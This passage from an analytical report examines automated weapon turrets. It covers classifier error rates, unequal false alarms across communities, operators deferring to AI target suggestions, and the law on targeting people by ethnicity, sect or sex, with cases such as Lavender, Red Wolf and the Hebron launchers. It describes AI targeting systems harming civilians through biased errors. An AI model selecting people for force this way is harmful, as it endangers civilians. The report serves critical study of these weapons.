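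The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this system as 99% accurate, because it classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 people correctly. A system that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy over the whole crowd is therefore a poor measure when nearly everyone in it is harmless. A buyer should ask how many of the people the system flags are fighters, and the manufacturer cannot answer without knowing how common fighters will be among the people who walk past the gun.

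The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens to the people the system flags. If guards search them, a hundred civilians are delayed ten minutes, which many would accept in order to catch nine gunmen, but if a turret fires at everyone flagged, it shoots those hundred civilians too.

The same error rates give better results when more of the people are fighters. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were fighters, the system would flag 900 of them and 90 others, so ten in eleven of its flags would be correct. During an organised assault, when most of the people coming over a fence are attackers, a mediocre classifier can look excellent. If an army judged its turret by that day and left it on through the following quiet year, the error rates would be the same, but a much larger share of its flags would be wrong.

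The example so far assumes that false alarms fall evenly on everyone. Suppose instead that 5,000 civilians from each of two communities pass the checkpoint, and that the false alarm rate is 3% for the first community and 0.5% for the second. The system wrongly flags 150 people from the first and 25 from the second. The average rate of 1.75% hides that the first community bears six-sevenths of the mistakes. Having more fighters in the first community would not justify the gap, since all 175 people flagged are civilians.

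The gap widens for people who have to pass every day. If errors were independent, someone from the first community who crossed twice a day for thirty days would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, against 26% for someone from the second. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the features of a person's face or gait that confuse the software will be the same the next day. Some people would therefore set it off almost every day and others never. Both communities would soon notice which one the gun stopped more often, whatever its owners said about their intentions.

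### How unequal the errors are in practice

A gap of six to one is plausible. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong far more often about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. Those programs did not identify anybody, though people often cite the paper as a study of face recognition. In 2019 NIST tested face recognition software on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False matches were more common among women, among East Asian and African people, and among the old and the very young, though algorithms varied a great deal.

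The software has improved greatly since then. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people, and current algorithms could find it even from a full-profile picture. The remaining failures involve very poor images, many years of ageing, children and injuries. But the software still makes more errors for some groups than for others. In the examples that NIST highlighted in December 2025, false alarms were about 200 times as frequent for East Asian women as for eastern European women, and about 19 times as frequent for West African women. In the best example, the rates for different groups stayed within a factor of three, so a buyer who looked at the tests could avoid the worst software.

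Part of the difference comes from the photographs NIST searched. They included more than three times as many East Asian as eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to match an East Asian woman to the wrong person, but that cannot account for a factor of 200. The photographs also included fewer than half as many West African as eastern European women, yet the software still falsely matched West African women far more often.

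NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of its tests, explains that false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good. One possible cause is that the software was trained on too few people from a group. Missed matches depend more on the photography, such as a camera that underexposes dark skin or is set at the wrong height. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the differences come largely from how developers built the software.

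False matches can depend as much on who is on the list as on the software. In Grother's worked example, 20,000 of the 100,000 people on the list belong to a group whose members the software confuses more easily. When 1,000 people from each group pass the camera, the software wrongly flags 200 from that group and 8 from the other. When one side in a conflict compiles the list, most of the people on it will come from the other side, and so will most of the people the software wrongly flags.

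These figures apply only roughly to turrets. NIST compared visa-style portraits with border photographs, whereas a turret's camera films strangers at a distance, in bad light and often from above, and Grother shows that very low-resolution pictures can produce false matches. NIST also compared people from different parts of the world, whereas two communities that have lived in the same valley for centuries may look so alike that face recognition works equally well on both. Any difference in how the turret treats them would then come from the list, the labels and the way people behave, which NIST does not measure.

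### Taken for a threat, or not seen at all

SIPRI identifies two ways a biased system can cause harm. It can misidentify a civilian as a target, or it can fail to detect someone who is there. SIPRI's evidence comes from existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so it shows how such harm could arise but not how often it does.

The report's clearest case of misidentification is a hunting party, which the system may classify as a target if its examples of enemy behaviour include groups of young men carrying weapons. It may do the same with guests firing into the air at a celebration. Carrying a gun is a good enough proxy for being a fighter only where ordinary people don't carry guns. People with disabilities are also at risk, because the system may have few examples of how they behave. A deaf person does not respond to a spoken challenge,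 and someone with a psychosocial or intellectual disability may respond by shouting. Software can mistake either behaviour for hostility. A frightened sentry might too, but colleagues or a relative at the gate can explain to the sentry what is happening.

Surrender is also hard for a weapon to recognise. In one of the workshop's cases, designers had programmed a weapon not to attack anyone who raised both arms above the head. Several experts objected that gestures of surrender vary with culture and situation. Surrenders are rare, too, so a system would have few examples to learn from. The workshop broadly agreed that nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon against people if it could not recognise the local ways of surrendering. South Korea's SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms, but that would not have met this test everywhere. A wounded person may be unable to raise their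 arms, and people facing the gun cannot know which gesture it recognises.

When a turret fails to detect a person, it will not aim at them, but it may fire at a target near them. SIPRI describes a system that may not register people in wheelchairs because its examples included none, and another that estimates the number of civilians in an area from phone activity and so misses those without phones. A turret may have a safeguard that stops it firing when a bystander is close to the target, but this protects only the bystanders it detects. The system can also become less reliable as a conflict goes on. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so a system built on pre-war examples will be least suited to detecting the people whom the war has injured.

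Experts disagree over when such errors break the law. Some of the experts SIPRI consulted doubt that very general profiles can satisfy the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, because that duty requires a judgement about the particular person. Others say the law of war gives armies wide discretion in drawing up profiles. Under either view, armies have less latitude once they know about the errors. SIPRI concludes that a criterion that is unreasonable and causes foreseeable, systematic errors may be unlawful, and that a negligent failure to take precautions can be a violation even if nobody intended the harm. An officer who leaves the gun on after seeing that its false alarm rate is 3% for one community and 0.5% for the other can no longer call the result an accident. Most of the experts would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and would not use them against people at all.

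### What an operator's approval corrects

Buyers often respond to these worries by requiring a person to approve each shot. Approval corrects a mistake only if that person has information the software lacks or is better at interpreting the same picture. An operator who sees a figure on a screen with the word "fighter" beside it may have neither advantage. At the checkpoint, a perfect operator would reject about 100 of the 109 suggestions, and would soon have to explain to a superior why he kept overruling a system that was 99% accurate.

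Experiments suggest that many people would defer to the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether figures in a simulation were enemy fighters or civilians, then reversed their judgements when a robot adviser disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. This weakens the case for a common proposal, that operators should decide before they see the machine's suggestion. However, the participants were not soldiers with real lives at stake, and real stakes might make people more careful.

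The software's suggestions can also influence operators after they are switched off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants who had classified images with the help of a biased system went on making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended them to ambiguous images. If an army switches off the suggestions from time to time to keep its operators alert, they may still use the software's criteria to decide who is an enemy. If the same operators label the next set of examples, they pass those criteria on.

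*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a military field study of ethical decisions, offers contrary evidence. None of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and many questioned whether a computer could understand morality. But people do not always notice that they are deferring, and these participants were judging a moral dilemma. One described the robot as "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". A turret's suggestion that a figure is a fighter is this kind of intelligence, so an operator could accept it even while distrusting the machine's moral judgment.

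Grother reports that face recognition algorithms are far better than people at comparing strangers, especially when the person is tired, untrained, under time pressure or looking at an unfamiliar group. People may do better with faces they know well, and at ruling out a match from some small feature. A local guard could therefore correct mistakes that an operator in a distant command centre would miss. In a sectarian conflict, though, that guard may be biased by family ties to one side and a grudge against the other.

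Human approval of a target is a better safeguard when it draws on new information. SIPRI recommends several layers of checks against other sources, with enough time to carry them out. The loudspeakers on the South Korean and Israeli sentry guns also helped operators get new information. But the people deciding have to use the information they have. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant, even though they already had video showing that the suspect was not pregnant.

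Privacy International adds that control cannot lie with a single operator, because others shape the decision when they design the system, supply its data and give the orders. An army can still measure what its operators contribute by mixing in suggestions it knows are false and counting how many they reject. They would need to reject a very high share. At the checkpoint, operators who rejected half of the false alarms and no real fighters would still approve shots at 9 fighters and 50 civilians.

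## Selecting people by ethnicity, sect or political side

Group targeting means choosing people to use force against because of their ethnicity, religion, sect, gender or political side. A turret does this whenever one of those characteristics is a reason for it to fire, whether the characteristic is in the target profile or was used to decide who went on a list. If a checkpoint gun wrongly flags one community six times as often as neighbouring communities, the cause may be careless engineering, or its owners may have intended it.

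Accidental bias and deliberate targeting of a group need different remedies. Engineers reduce accidental bias by gathering more representative examples, testing the weapon on each community and correcting the errors they find. If the owners intend to target one community, the same work makes the gun better at identifying its members.

### The word "unintended" in the UN draft

The Geneva draft of December 2025 calls for states to take measures against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", but has no equivalent clause on intended bias. SIPRI similarly defines bias as an unintentional and unfair inclination towards or against certain people, because that is what states have complained about. Some experts use the word neutrally, so that a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank is also biased, although this is not seen as a problem.

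At a UN side event on the SIPRI report, the disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson warned that a machine's bias might "not be a mistake at all", because somebody could deliberately program a weapon to target people with certain identities (*Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, 2025). Other campaigners have concentrated on keeping the existing clause. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to preserve the references to preventing bias. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, proposed the term "algorithmic bias", which would at least remove the question of intent. The coalition mainly argued that nobody can eliminate such bias, and it gives this as one reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

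The revised draft that the chair circulated on 3 September 2026, a day before delegates adopted the final text, still contained provisions on bias, which Armenia welcomed, according to a United Nations transcript. In the December draft, the clause was only a "should", listed among steps for states to take in addition to their legal obligations. It may never become binding, since in November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

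The omission of deliberate bias has a reasonable explanation. The December clause calls for states to reduce bias "as much as possible", which makes sense for errors that nobody can fully remove, but not for killing people because of their religion, which states must not do at all. Other rules already prohibit most deliberate group targeting, and the draft restates one of them. The omission matters mainly where those rules are unclear, especially when a government says it is targeting fighters and only using ethnicity or sex to find them.

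### Laws against deliberate selection

The ban on attacking civilians applies most directly. Belonging to a sect, voting for a party or cheering for a militia does not make anyone a fighter, so using a gun set to fire at people for these reasons is an attack on civilians. Anyone who deliberately sets a gun this way in an armed conflict commits a war crime, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that they hated the group.

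The Geneva draft applies this ban to autonomous weapons (LAWS), and delegates argued in September over how to word it. The chair said that individual civilians can lose their protection in some circumstances, but that the civilian population as a whole never can. The United States wanted the text to refer to individual civilians "protected under IHL" (international humanitarian law). It also proposed replacing "by LAWS" with "by means of LAWS" in the phrase "attack by LAWS", arguing that weapons are not persons, according to a United Nations transcript. Under the chair's distinction, a turret's owner may be able to argue that one man it fired on had joined the fighting, but cannot use that argument to justify targeting a whole neighbourhood.

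Persecution is a separate crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, defines it as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity. The grounds include politics, ethnicity, religion and gender. Persecution does not require a war, but it is a crime against humanity only as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which a state or an organisation must have adopted as its policy. A single gun on a roof would therefore not normally be enough, but a chain of guns along the edge of a district might be, as might one gun used in a wider campaign of expulsion.

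Persecution also requires proof that the perpetrators chose their victims because of the group. An officer who leaves a turret running despite knowing that it makes errors about one community shows indifference, which is some evidence of such a purpose, but much weaker evidence than a target profile that names the community.

Genocide is harder to prove because the Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group as such. The states that drafted it left out political groups, so a campaign to kill a party's supporters could be persecution but not genocide. Courts usually have to infer intent from a pattern of killing. A weapon's settings would be unusually good evidence that its owners meant to kill members of a group, but would not by themselves prove that they meant to destroy the group.

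The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty, protects everyone from being arbitrarily deprived of life and guarantees equal protection of the law without discrimination. Even in a public emergency, states may not suspend rights in a way that discriminates solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. These rules apply to a police turret in peacetime, and they cover searches, delays and spoken challenges as well as shooting.

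States disagree over how far the Geneva text should acknowledge this law. An earlier version required states to use autonomous weapons in accordance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Panama and Bangladesh supported the wide wording because human rights law can also be relevant, and Bangladesh mentioned international criminal law too. Israel objected that it could bring in obligations from other legal regimes, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate. The chair then took wording from the preamble of the CCW. He later described the result as a requirement to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both sides can probably accept that phrase because they can read it differently. Panama can say that it includes the Covenant,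 which the International Court of Justice has held since 1996 continues to apply in war, while Israel can say that it means the law of war.

### Whether adverse distinction covers attacks

Humanitarian law has its own rule against discrimination, the ban on adverse distinction. This means treating people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex, political opinion or similar criteria. The ban applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to SIPRI, it clearly protects people in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners. A camp commander who denies food to some prisoners because of their sexual orientation violates it. A commander who serves everybody the same meal may also violate it if some prisoners' religion forbids them to eat that meal.

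The law is unsettled on whether the ban on adverse distinction also governs attacks. Some states and experts have said that it does, but most states have not taken a position. Shooting civilians of one sect is illegal anyway, so the question matters when the targets are lawful. Suppose an army faces two enemy units, one recruited from a minority that the army despises. Its turret fires without warning on the minority's soldiers, while a loudspeaker invites the others to surrender. The rule of distinction does not forbid shooting either unit, since all of them are fighters who have not yet surrendered, and the crime of persecution concerns attacks on civilians. The ban on adverse distinction would prohibit this practice if it covers attacks.

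SIPRI sets out a test, which legal scholars have borrowed from human rights law, for when a distinction is arbitrary. The distinction must treat people unfavourably compared with others in a relevantly similar situation, rest on an identifiable characteristic such as race or gender, and have no objective and reasonable justification. The two enemy units appear to meet every part of this test.

Commanders can choose among lawful targets and have no duty to spread their fire evenly. Applying the rule to attacks would not change this, because the test allows distinctions made for an objective reason. A commander who attacks a unit because it is holding a bridge has such a reason. So does an army that fires on the soldiers of the state it is fighting, even though nearly all of them share a nationality. A commander who attacks a unit because of its members' religion has no objective reason for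 the choice.

SIPRI adds that states arguably have to prevent discriminatory effects in any case, because they must take constant care to spare civilians. That argument would apply to a turret whose warnings only one community can understand, but it would not protect the minority's soldiers, since they are not civilians.

### A uniformed army and a militia without uniforms

How these rules apply depends on what the gun selects people for, as five cases show. The simplest is a turret on a front line that fires at soldiers in the enemy's uniform. Nearly everyone it shoots may belong to one nation and perhaps one religion, but the gun selects them by their uniform. It would also fire at a foreigner who had enlisted, but not at a citizen in civilian clothes. The enemy's own government issued the uniform partly so that others could tell its soldiers from its civilians, and a soldier who leaves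 the army can take it off. The gun may still wrongly shoot medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender, but these are failures of distinction, not group targeting.

Suppose the enemy is a militia of 600 people who wear no uniform and all come from one community of 60,000. Treating membership of the community as a sign of belonging to the militia would be wrong for 99 of every 100 members. The turret's owners may be tempted to do so because every militiaman comes from that community.

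Owners rarely select targets by ethnicity or sect directly. They are more likely to choose behaviour that they associate with a militia, which may be ordinary in the community. SIPRI gives the example of a system that may treat local religious practices around a house as enemy activity and classify the house as a military target. Worshippers would then make the house a target by going there, even though nobody had entered a religion into the software. No proxy avoids this problem entirely, because members of a militia without uniforms live among their neighbours and do most of the same things.

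If a militia accepts nobody from the other community, a man's ethnicity can rule him out as a member, so it is relevant evidence. But a gun that used ethnicity as one clue among several would need less other evidence to shoot a man from the militia's community than a man from the other community who walked up to the same fence at the same hour, carrying the same bag. An innocent man from the militia's community could not change this by behaving differently.

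SIPRI quotes an observation that humanitarian law does not explicitly exclude using identity markers to identify fighters in wars between states. SIPRI concludes that proxies built on cultural stereotypes are unlikely to be sufficient alone, which leaves open how much they may contribute. For turrets, the duty to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt gives a firmer answer. If a clue matches 99 innocent people for each fighter, the doubt remains. Evidence strong enough to remove it, such as seeing the person open fire, makes their ethnicity unnecessary.

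### Commanders on a list

A turret that fires only at named commanders, identified by their faces, is further from group targeting, provided they are listed because of what they do. They may all belong to one community without the list being discriminatory, just as the leaders of a nationalist militia usually all belong to that nation. One test is whether the list would include someone with the same role but a different background, and leave out someone with the same background but a different role. If a preacher, a newspaper editor and a commander's brother are then added, the list has become a way of targeting a political side, even though it still names individuals.

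Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case of compiling a list on a large scale. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. According to the magazine, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war, and officers knew that about one in ten was marked wrongly. Acheson cites a source in that report who said that the human check took about 20 seconds and consisted of confirming that the target was male.

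The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling The Guardian that it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. A database that combines sources could also produce a ranking, so the two accounts differ less on what the software is than on how officers used it. They contradict each other on human checking of targets. The magazine's sources were anonymous, which is normal for serving intelligence officers, and the military has not published records that would show which account is correct.

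Even if +972's account is accurate, it does not show that the software selected people for being Palestinian. The declared criterion was membership of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, which the law of war allows as a basis for targeting, but the military reportedly applied it loosely. One of the magazine's sources said that the category had covered employees of a security ministry run by Hamas, whom he did not consider militants. Because Hamas governed Gaza, a loose definition of its members could include many people who had only worked for the government. A list of fighters can in this way become a list of people on one political side without any announced change of policy.

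### A checkpoint that only one community must pass

Suppose a gun's software applies the same profile to everyone and makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone, but the authorities have put the gun at a checkpoint that only one community has to use. Every false alarm then falls on that community. A test of the software would find no bias, because the discrimination comes from the order that makes that community use the checkpoint.

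Hebron, a city in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, has checkpoints of this kind, though the system there recognises faces and does not fire. According to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), Palestinians are the only racial group living in H2, the part of the city under Israeli military rule, who must use its checkpoints. About 33,000 Palestinians and 850 Israeli settlers live there. Witnesses described encountering a face recognition system called Red Wolf in 2022 at Checkpoint 56, which had at least 24 cameras on the outside. Amnesty found that the system relies on databases that hold only Palestinians' data and that it records people who never knowingly registered. It also found that the authorities use such databases to decide whether a person may enter or leave a neighbourhood.

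Soldiers had collected many of the faces themselves. The veterans' organisation Breaking the Silence told Amnesty that since 2020 commanders had instructed soldiers to photograph as many Palestinians as possible with a phone app, Blue Wolf, which ranked units by the number of pictures they took. A Palestinian woman in East Jerusalem, where the police run a different camera network, said she felt "like you are always being treated as if you are a target".

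Amnesty concluded that the system helps to maintain apartheid. It accepted that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims, but found that the authorities carried them out in a disproportionate and discriminatory way. Its researchers did not approach Israeli officials during the research because of the risk of leaks and to their own safety. They wrote to them on 19 April 2023 and had no reply when the report appeared about two weeks later, so it contains little of Israel's side. The military told The New York Times that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily routine. It did not confirm that Red Wolf exists.

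The strongest argument for checking people in Hebron is that Palestinians have attacked soldiers and settlers there. The attacks are a reason to check people who approach a guarded place, but they do not explain why only one community's residents must be checked. In July 2024, the International Court of Justice found in an advisory opinion that Israel's wider restrictions on Palestinians in the occupied territory amounted to systemic discrimination based on race, religion and ethnic origin, among other grounds. Israel rejected the opinion.

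The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled on a much simpler checkpoint in *Timishev v. Russia* (2005). In 1999 Russian police had refused to let Ilya Timishev, a Chechen lawyer, drive into a neighbouring region because a senior officer had ordered them not to admit Chechens. The government said Timishev had tried to jump the queue. The court found discrimination, and held that no difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin can be justified in a modern democratic society. It also noted that Russian identity documents do not state ethnicity. The order therefore affected anyone the police took for a Chechen, rightly or wrongly.

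The word "decisively" leaves some room for ethnicity as a minor factor when police choose whom to question. This leeway could not justify a gun at a checkpoint for one community, because ethnicity decides who comes within its range. In Hebron, where Red Wolf already sorts people, the army has also installed a remote-controlled launcher for less-lethal rounds, but there is no evidence that Red Wolf controls it.

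### A classifier that reads sect without error

The last case is a hypothetical classifier that always identifies a person's sect correctly. Most objections to automated target selection would not apply to it, because it would produce no false matches, have no gap in error rates between communities, and leave an operator nothing to correct.

A turret that used this classifier to decide whom to shoot would still kill civilians, including children, because the trait it identifies so accurately does not make anyone a lawful target. Every civilian it hit would be the victim of an intentional attack, and its owners could not plead mistake. The turret's reliability would help the prosecution show that the victims were the people the owners meant to hit.

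Selecting people by sect arguably makes no difference to the person shot, and a gun that fires on everybody in the street may kill more people, but targeting a group also affects those who survive. Someone who lives near an ordinary front line can reduce the danger by staying away from soldiers and military buildings. Members of a targeted sect can't reduce the danger from a sect-reading gun by behaving differently, and after each death the other members know that they too are targets. This is a reason to treat persecution as a separate crime instead of an aggravated form of murder.

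The classifier is also hard to imagine in detail, because sect is not a physical trait that a better camera could detect. A person may have been born into one sect, married into another and stopped believing in either. Parents may disagree about which sect their child belongs to. Somebody would have to decide what counted as the correct answer before a machine could give it, and in practice that person would be an official or a militia leader.

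In Rwanda, Belgian colonial administrators sorted the population into ethnic groups in the 1930s and recorded each person's group on an identity card. Children took their father's group. During the genocide of 1994, killers at roadblocks demanded to see the cards. They could read the group on a card without error, but an earlier government had imposed that classification.

In 2003, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal explained that a Serb whom the perpetrators mistook for a Muslim could still be a victim of persecution, because the crime depends on the perpetrator's reason for choosing the victim. The case concerned Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison where Serb forces held Muslim civilians. So the owner of a gun that selected targets by sect could not escape a persecution charge by pointing out that the gun had misidentified many of the dead.

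Software that labels people by ethnicity exists, though it is far from infallible. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had screened faces about 500,000 times in one month to check whether they belonged to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. In December 2020 The Washington Post reported on a document that IPVM, a firm that researches surveillance equipment, had found on Huawei's website. The document described a 2018 test, on Huawei equipment, of software from the Chinese company Megvii that could send police a "Uighur alarm". That month IPVM also found that Alibaba's cloud business had offered a feature for detecting ethnic minorities.

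Huawei replied that the document described only a test and that nobody had put the function to real use. Megvii said its systems were not designed to target or label ethnic groups. Alibaba said it was dismayed, that customers had never used the feature, and that it had removed ethnic tags from its product. These replies may be true of the particular products, but they do not explain why several companies built the function. Ordinary face recognition would have been enough to find named suspects, whereas an ethnicity label is useful only to someone who wants to treat a whole group differently.

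No public report connects this software to a weapon, and the test results are weak evidence of how well it works on a street. Even if it is inaccurate, police who trusted its alarm would stop people for being Uyghur or looking Uyghur, when they had done nothing suspicious.

### Men of fighting age

Sex is the group characteristic that armies most openly treat as a sign that someone is a fighter. Most fighters in most wars are men, so a soldier in a combat zone has some reason to be more wary of an adult man than of an elderly woman. But in nearly every war most men are not fighting, so a gun that fired at every man of fighting age would mostly hit civilians.

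The New York Times reported in May 2012 that the US government had adopted a method of counting drone strike casualties that in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved their innocence after their deaths. Officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that people found with a senior member of al-Qaeda were probably up to no good. A year later the White House stated that military-age males may be non-combatants, and denied that it deemed all such men near a target to be combatants.

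The newspaper described a rule for counting the dead, not for choosing whom to attack. But such a rule affects later attacks, because commanders who are told that a strike killed no civilians have no reason to be more careful next time. Acheson's example of "signature strikes" relates more directly to targeting. In these strikes, the United States attacked people whose observed behaviour matched a pattern, without substantial intelligence about who they were. Acheson worries that programmers could write the same signatures into an autonomous weapon.

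The human check that +972 described used sex to find errors. The magazine's sources said that the armed groups in Gaza had no women in their ranks, so a woman's name on the list indicated a mistake, and an officer who noticed it would reject the target. This is a sensible way to remove errors, but it works only for women. A man whom the software had wrongly marked passed the check because he was male, as a real militant would, so human approval gave male civilians almost no protection. Acheson calls the resulting treatment of men as militants an act of gender-based violence.

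Women do fight elsewhere, and SIPRI notes that a system with examples only of male fighters may fail to recognise female ones. An army that selected targets by sex would shoot men who are not fighters and miss some women who are. Male civilians could not safely fetch water or take their children out of the area.

The presumption is most dangerous when an army combines it with ethnicity or religion. After capturing the Bosnian town of Srebrenica in July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces separated the Muslim men and boys from the women and killed more than 7,000 of them. Lawyers for General Radislav Krstić argued that killing only men of military age showed an aim to remove a military threat, not to destroy a people. The tribunal's appeals judges rejected this in 2004 because the killers had made no effort to separate soldiers from civilians, and because the dead included boys and elderly men, which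 made "military age" a misnomer. The judges confirmed that the killings were genocide but reduced Krstić's own conviction to aiding and abetting it.

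## Non-lethal demonstration and lethal use

People who own or build automated guns often answer objections by calling their gun non-lethal, which can mean four different things. It can mean a harmless demonstration, in which the gun fires at a wall or a dummy, or doesn't fire at all, and nobody watching has reason to feel threatened. It can mean a display that injures nobody but is meant to frighten people the owners might shoot later, as when a militia puts an unloaded turret on a roof and lets it follow the families across the road. It can mean less-lethal force, which is hitting people with gas, sponge-tipped rounds or something painful to make them stop or leave. Or it can mean that a gun that can kill is loaded with less-lethal rounds for the moment, so that only the ammunition is non-lethal.

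Owners can use the same turret in all four ways within a month, and people in the street cannot tell how it is being used on a given day. The law treats each use differently. A demonstration on private land raises few questions beyond ordinary gun law. A display can be unlawful even if it hurts nobody, because the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions prohibit threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. That purpose is hard to prove, since a militia will say that its turret only deters attackers. In policing, every less-lethal shot must still meet the rules on necessity and warning, because it is a use of force. When a lethal gun is loaded with less-lethal rounds, the danger depends largely on who may change the rounds and who would find out.

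### The launchers in Hebron and Al-Aroub

In autumn 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled launchers at two places in the occupied West Bank where soldiers and young Palestinians often clashed. One stood over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where soldiers were also starting to use the face recognition system Red Wolf. A pair stood on a guard tower above the crowded Al-Aroub refugee camp. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* reported that the launchers fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and use artificial intelligence to track targets. Soldiers inside a guard tower choose a target and press a button, so the launchers are automated turrets with a human in the loop.

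The Israeli army described the launchers as a pilot. According to VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*, a spokesman told *Haaretz* that the army was examining remote systems for approved means of crowd dispersal, and that this "does not include remote control of live gunfire". In a statement reported in Min's *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*, the army again ruled out remote-controlled live gunfire and said it regulates the launchers like its other weapons.

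Michal Mor, the chief executive of the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said that there is always "a man in the loop" who decides on the legitimate target. She also said that once the soldier has locked on and pressed the trigger, the system releases the round only at that target and cannot hit a bystander. So the software helps time the shot at a person the soldier has chosen. Better accuracy is a believable benefit when a soldier fires a sponge-tipped round at one stone-thrower, although no weapon can guarantee that it will never hit a bystander. Mor's claim makes little sense for tear gas, which reaches everybody near where it lands. Residents of Al-Aroub told the Los Angeles Times that the launchers had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," said Hussein al Muzyeen, a shopkeeper.

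Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student in the camp, told reporters that the launcher "fires by itself". In Min's fuller account, he said that a soldier sees a boy and "presses a button or something", and then the weapon fires by itself. This agrees with the manufacturer's description and is poor evidence that the weapon is autonomous. Abu Hishesh also said that it was faster than the soldiers, and other residents said that it fired without warning. Distance alone does not explain the lack of warnings, because a loudspeaker would let a soldier challenge someone from inside a tower, as operators of the South Korean and Israeli sentry guns could.

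The army says the launchers keep soldiers out of danger, make supervision easier and let them aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body. The reports give no figures for rounds fired, people hit or injuries, and no comparison with soldiers on foot, although pilots are usually held to measure such things. Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, objected to the test itself, saying, "We are not a training and simulation for Israeli companies." Unlike participants in a medical trial, people in Al-Aroub could not refuse to take part.

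### How often less-lethal rounds kill or maim

Rubber, plastic and sponge-tipped rounds, which doctors call kinetic impact projectiles, work by hitting the body hard. The standard estimate of the harm they do comes from a 2017 systematic review in BMJ Open by Rohini Haar and colleagues, *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*. It covered 26 studies with 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 (about 3%) died and 300 (about 15%) were permanently disabled.

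These are shares of the injured people described in medical studies, not of everyone hit. People who go home with a bruise never enter a study, so the risk per hit must be lower. The risk per round fired is lower still, because most rounds miss or only bruise. Figures from Northern Ireland give a rough idea of that risk. The British army introduced rubber bullets there in 1970 as a humane alternative to live fire, and soldiers and police later changed to plastic ones. They fired more than 120,000 rubber and plastic bullets and killed 17 people, eight of them children, which is roughly one death for every 7,000 rounds.

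In the BMJ Open review, rounds that hit the head or neck caused about half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the permanent disabilities. This gives some weight to the army's claim about careful aiming, because a launcher that reliably hit legs would avoid most of the worst injuries. It would also come closer to the UN's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons, which says police should generally aim such rounds at the lower abdomen or legs of a violent individual, to stop an imminent threat of injury. But better aim would not stop a soldier from choosing the wrong person, or from firing at the right one when nobody is in danger.

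Later medical reports describe further injuries. Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman (2021), in *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles*, described 14 patients who came to one hospital within 48 hours during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They concluded that such weapons may be unsuitable for crowd control, especially when police depart from guidelines. The injury rate is unknown because nobody counted the rounds or the people hit. The review *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* found a long and continuing series of eye injuries there from ammunition that releases many projectiles at once. It warns that underreporting of the risks may encourage "increasingly liberal use".

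Tear gas kills and disables a much smaller share of the people it injures. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 31 studies of tear gas and pepper spray with 5,131 injured people, of whom two died and 58 were permanently disabled. Some of the severe injuries came from canisters striking people, which better aiming might prevent. Others came from long exposure or from gas in enclosed spaces, which a household in Al-Aroub may face if it shuts its windows after the gas has got in.

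### Tear gas in policing and in war

Police may fire tear gas at a crowd, but an army may not fire it at enemy soldiers, even though it may lawfully shoot them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but bans riot control agents "as a method of warfare". The treaty defines a riot control agent as a chemical that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends.

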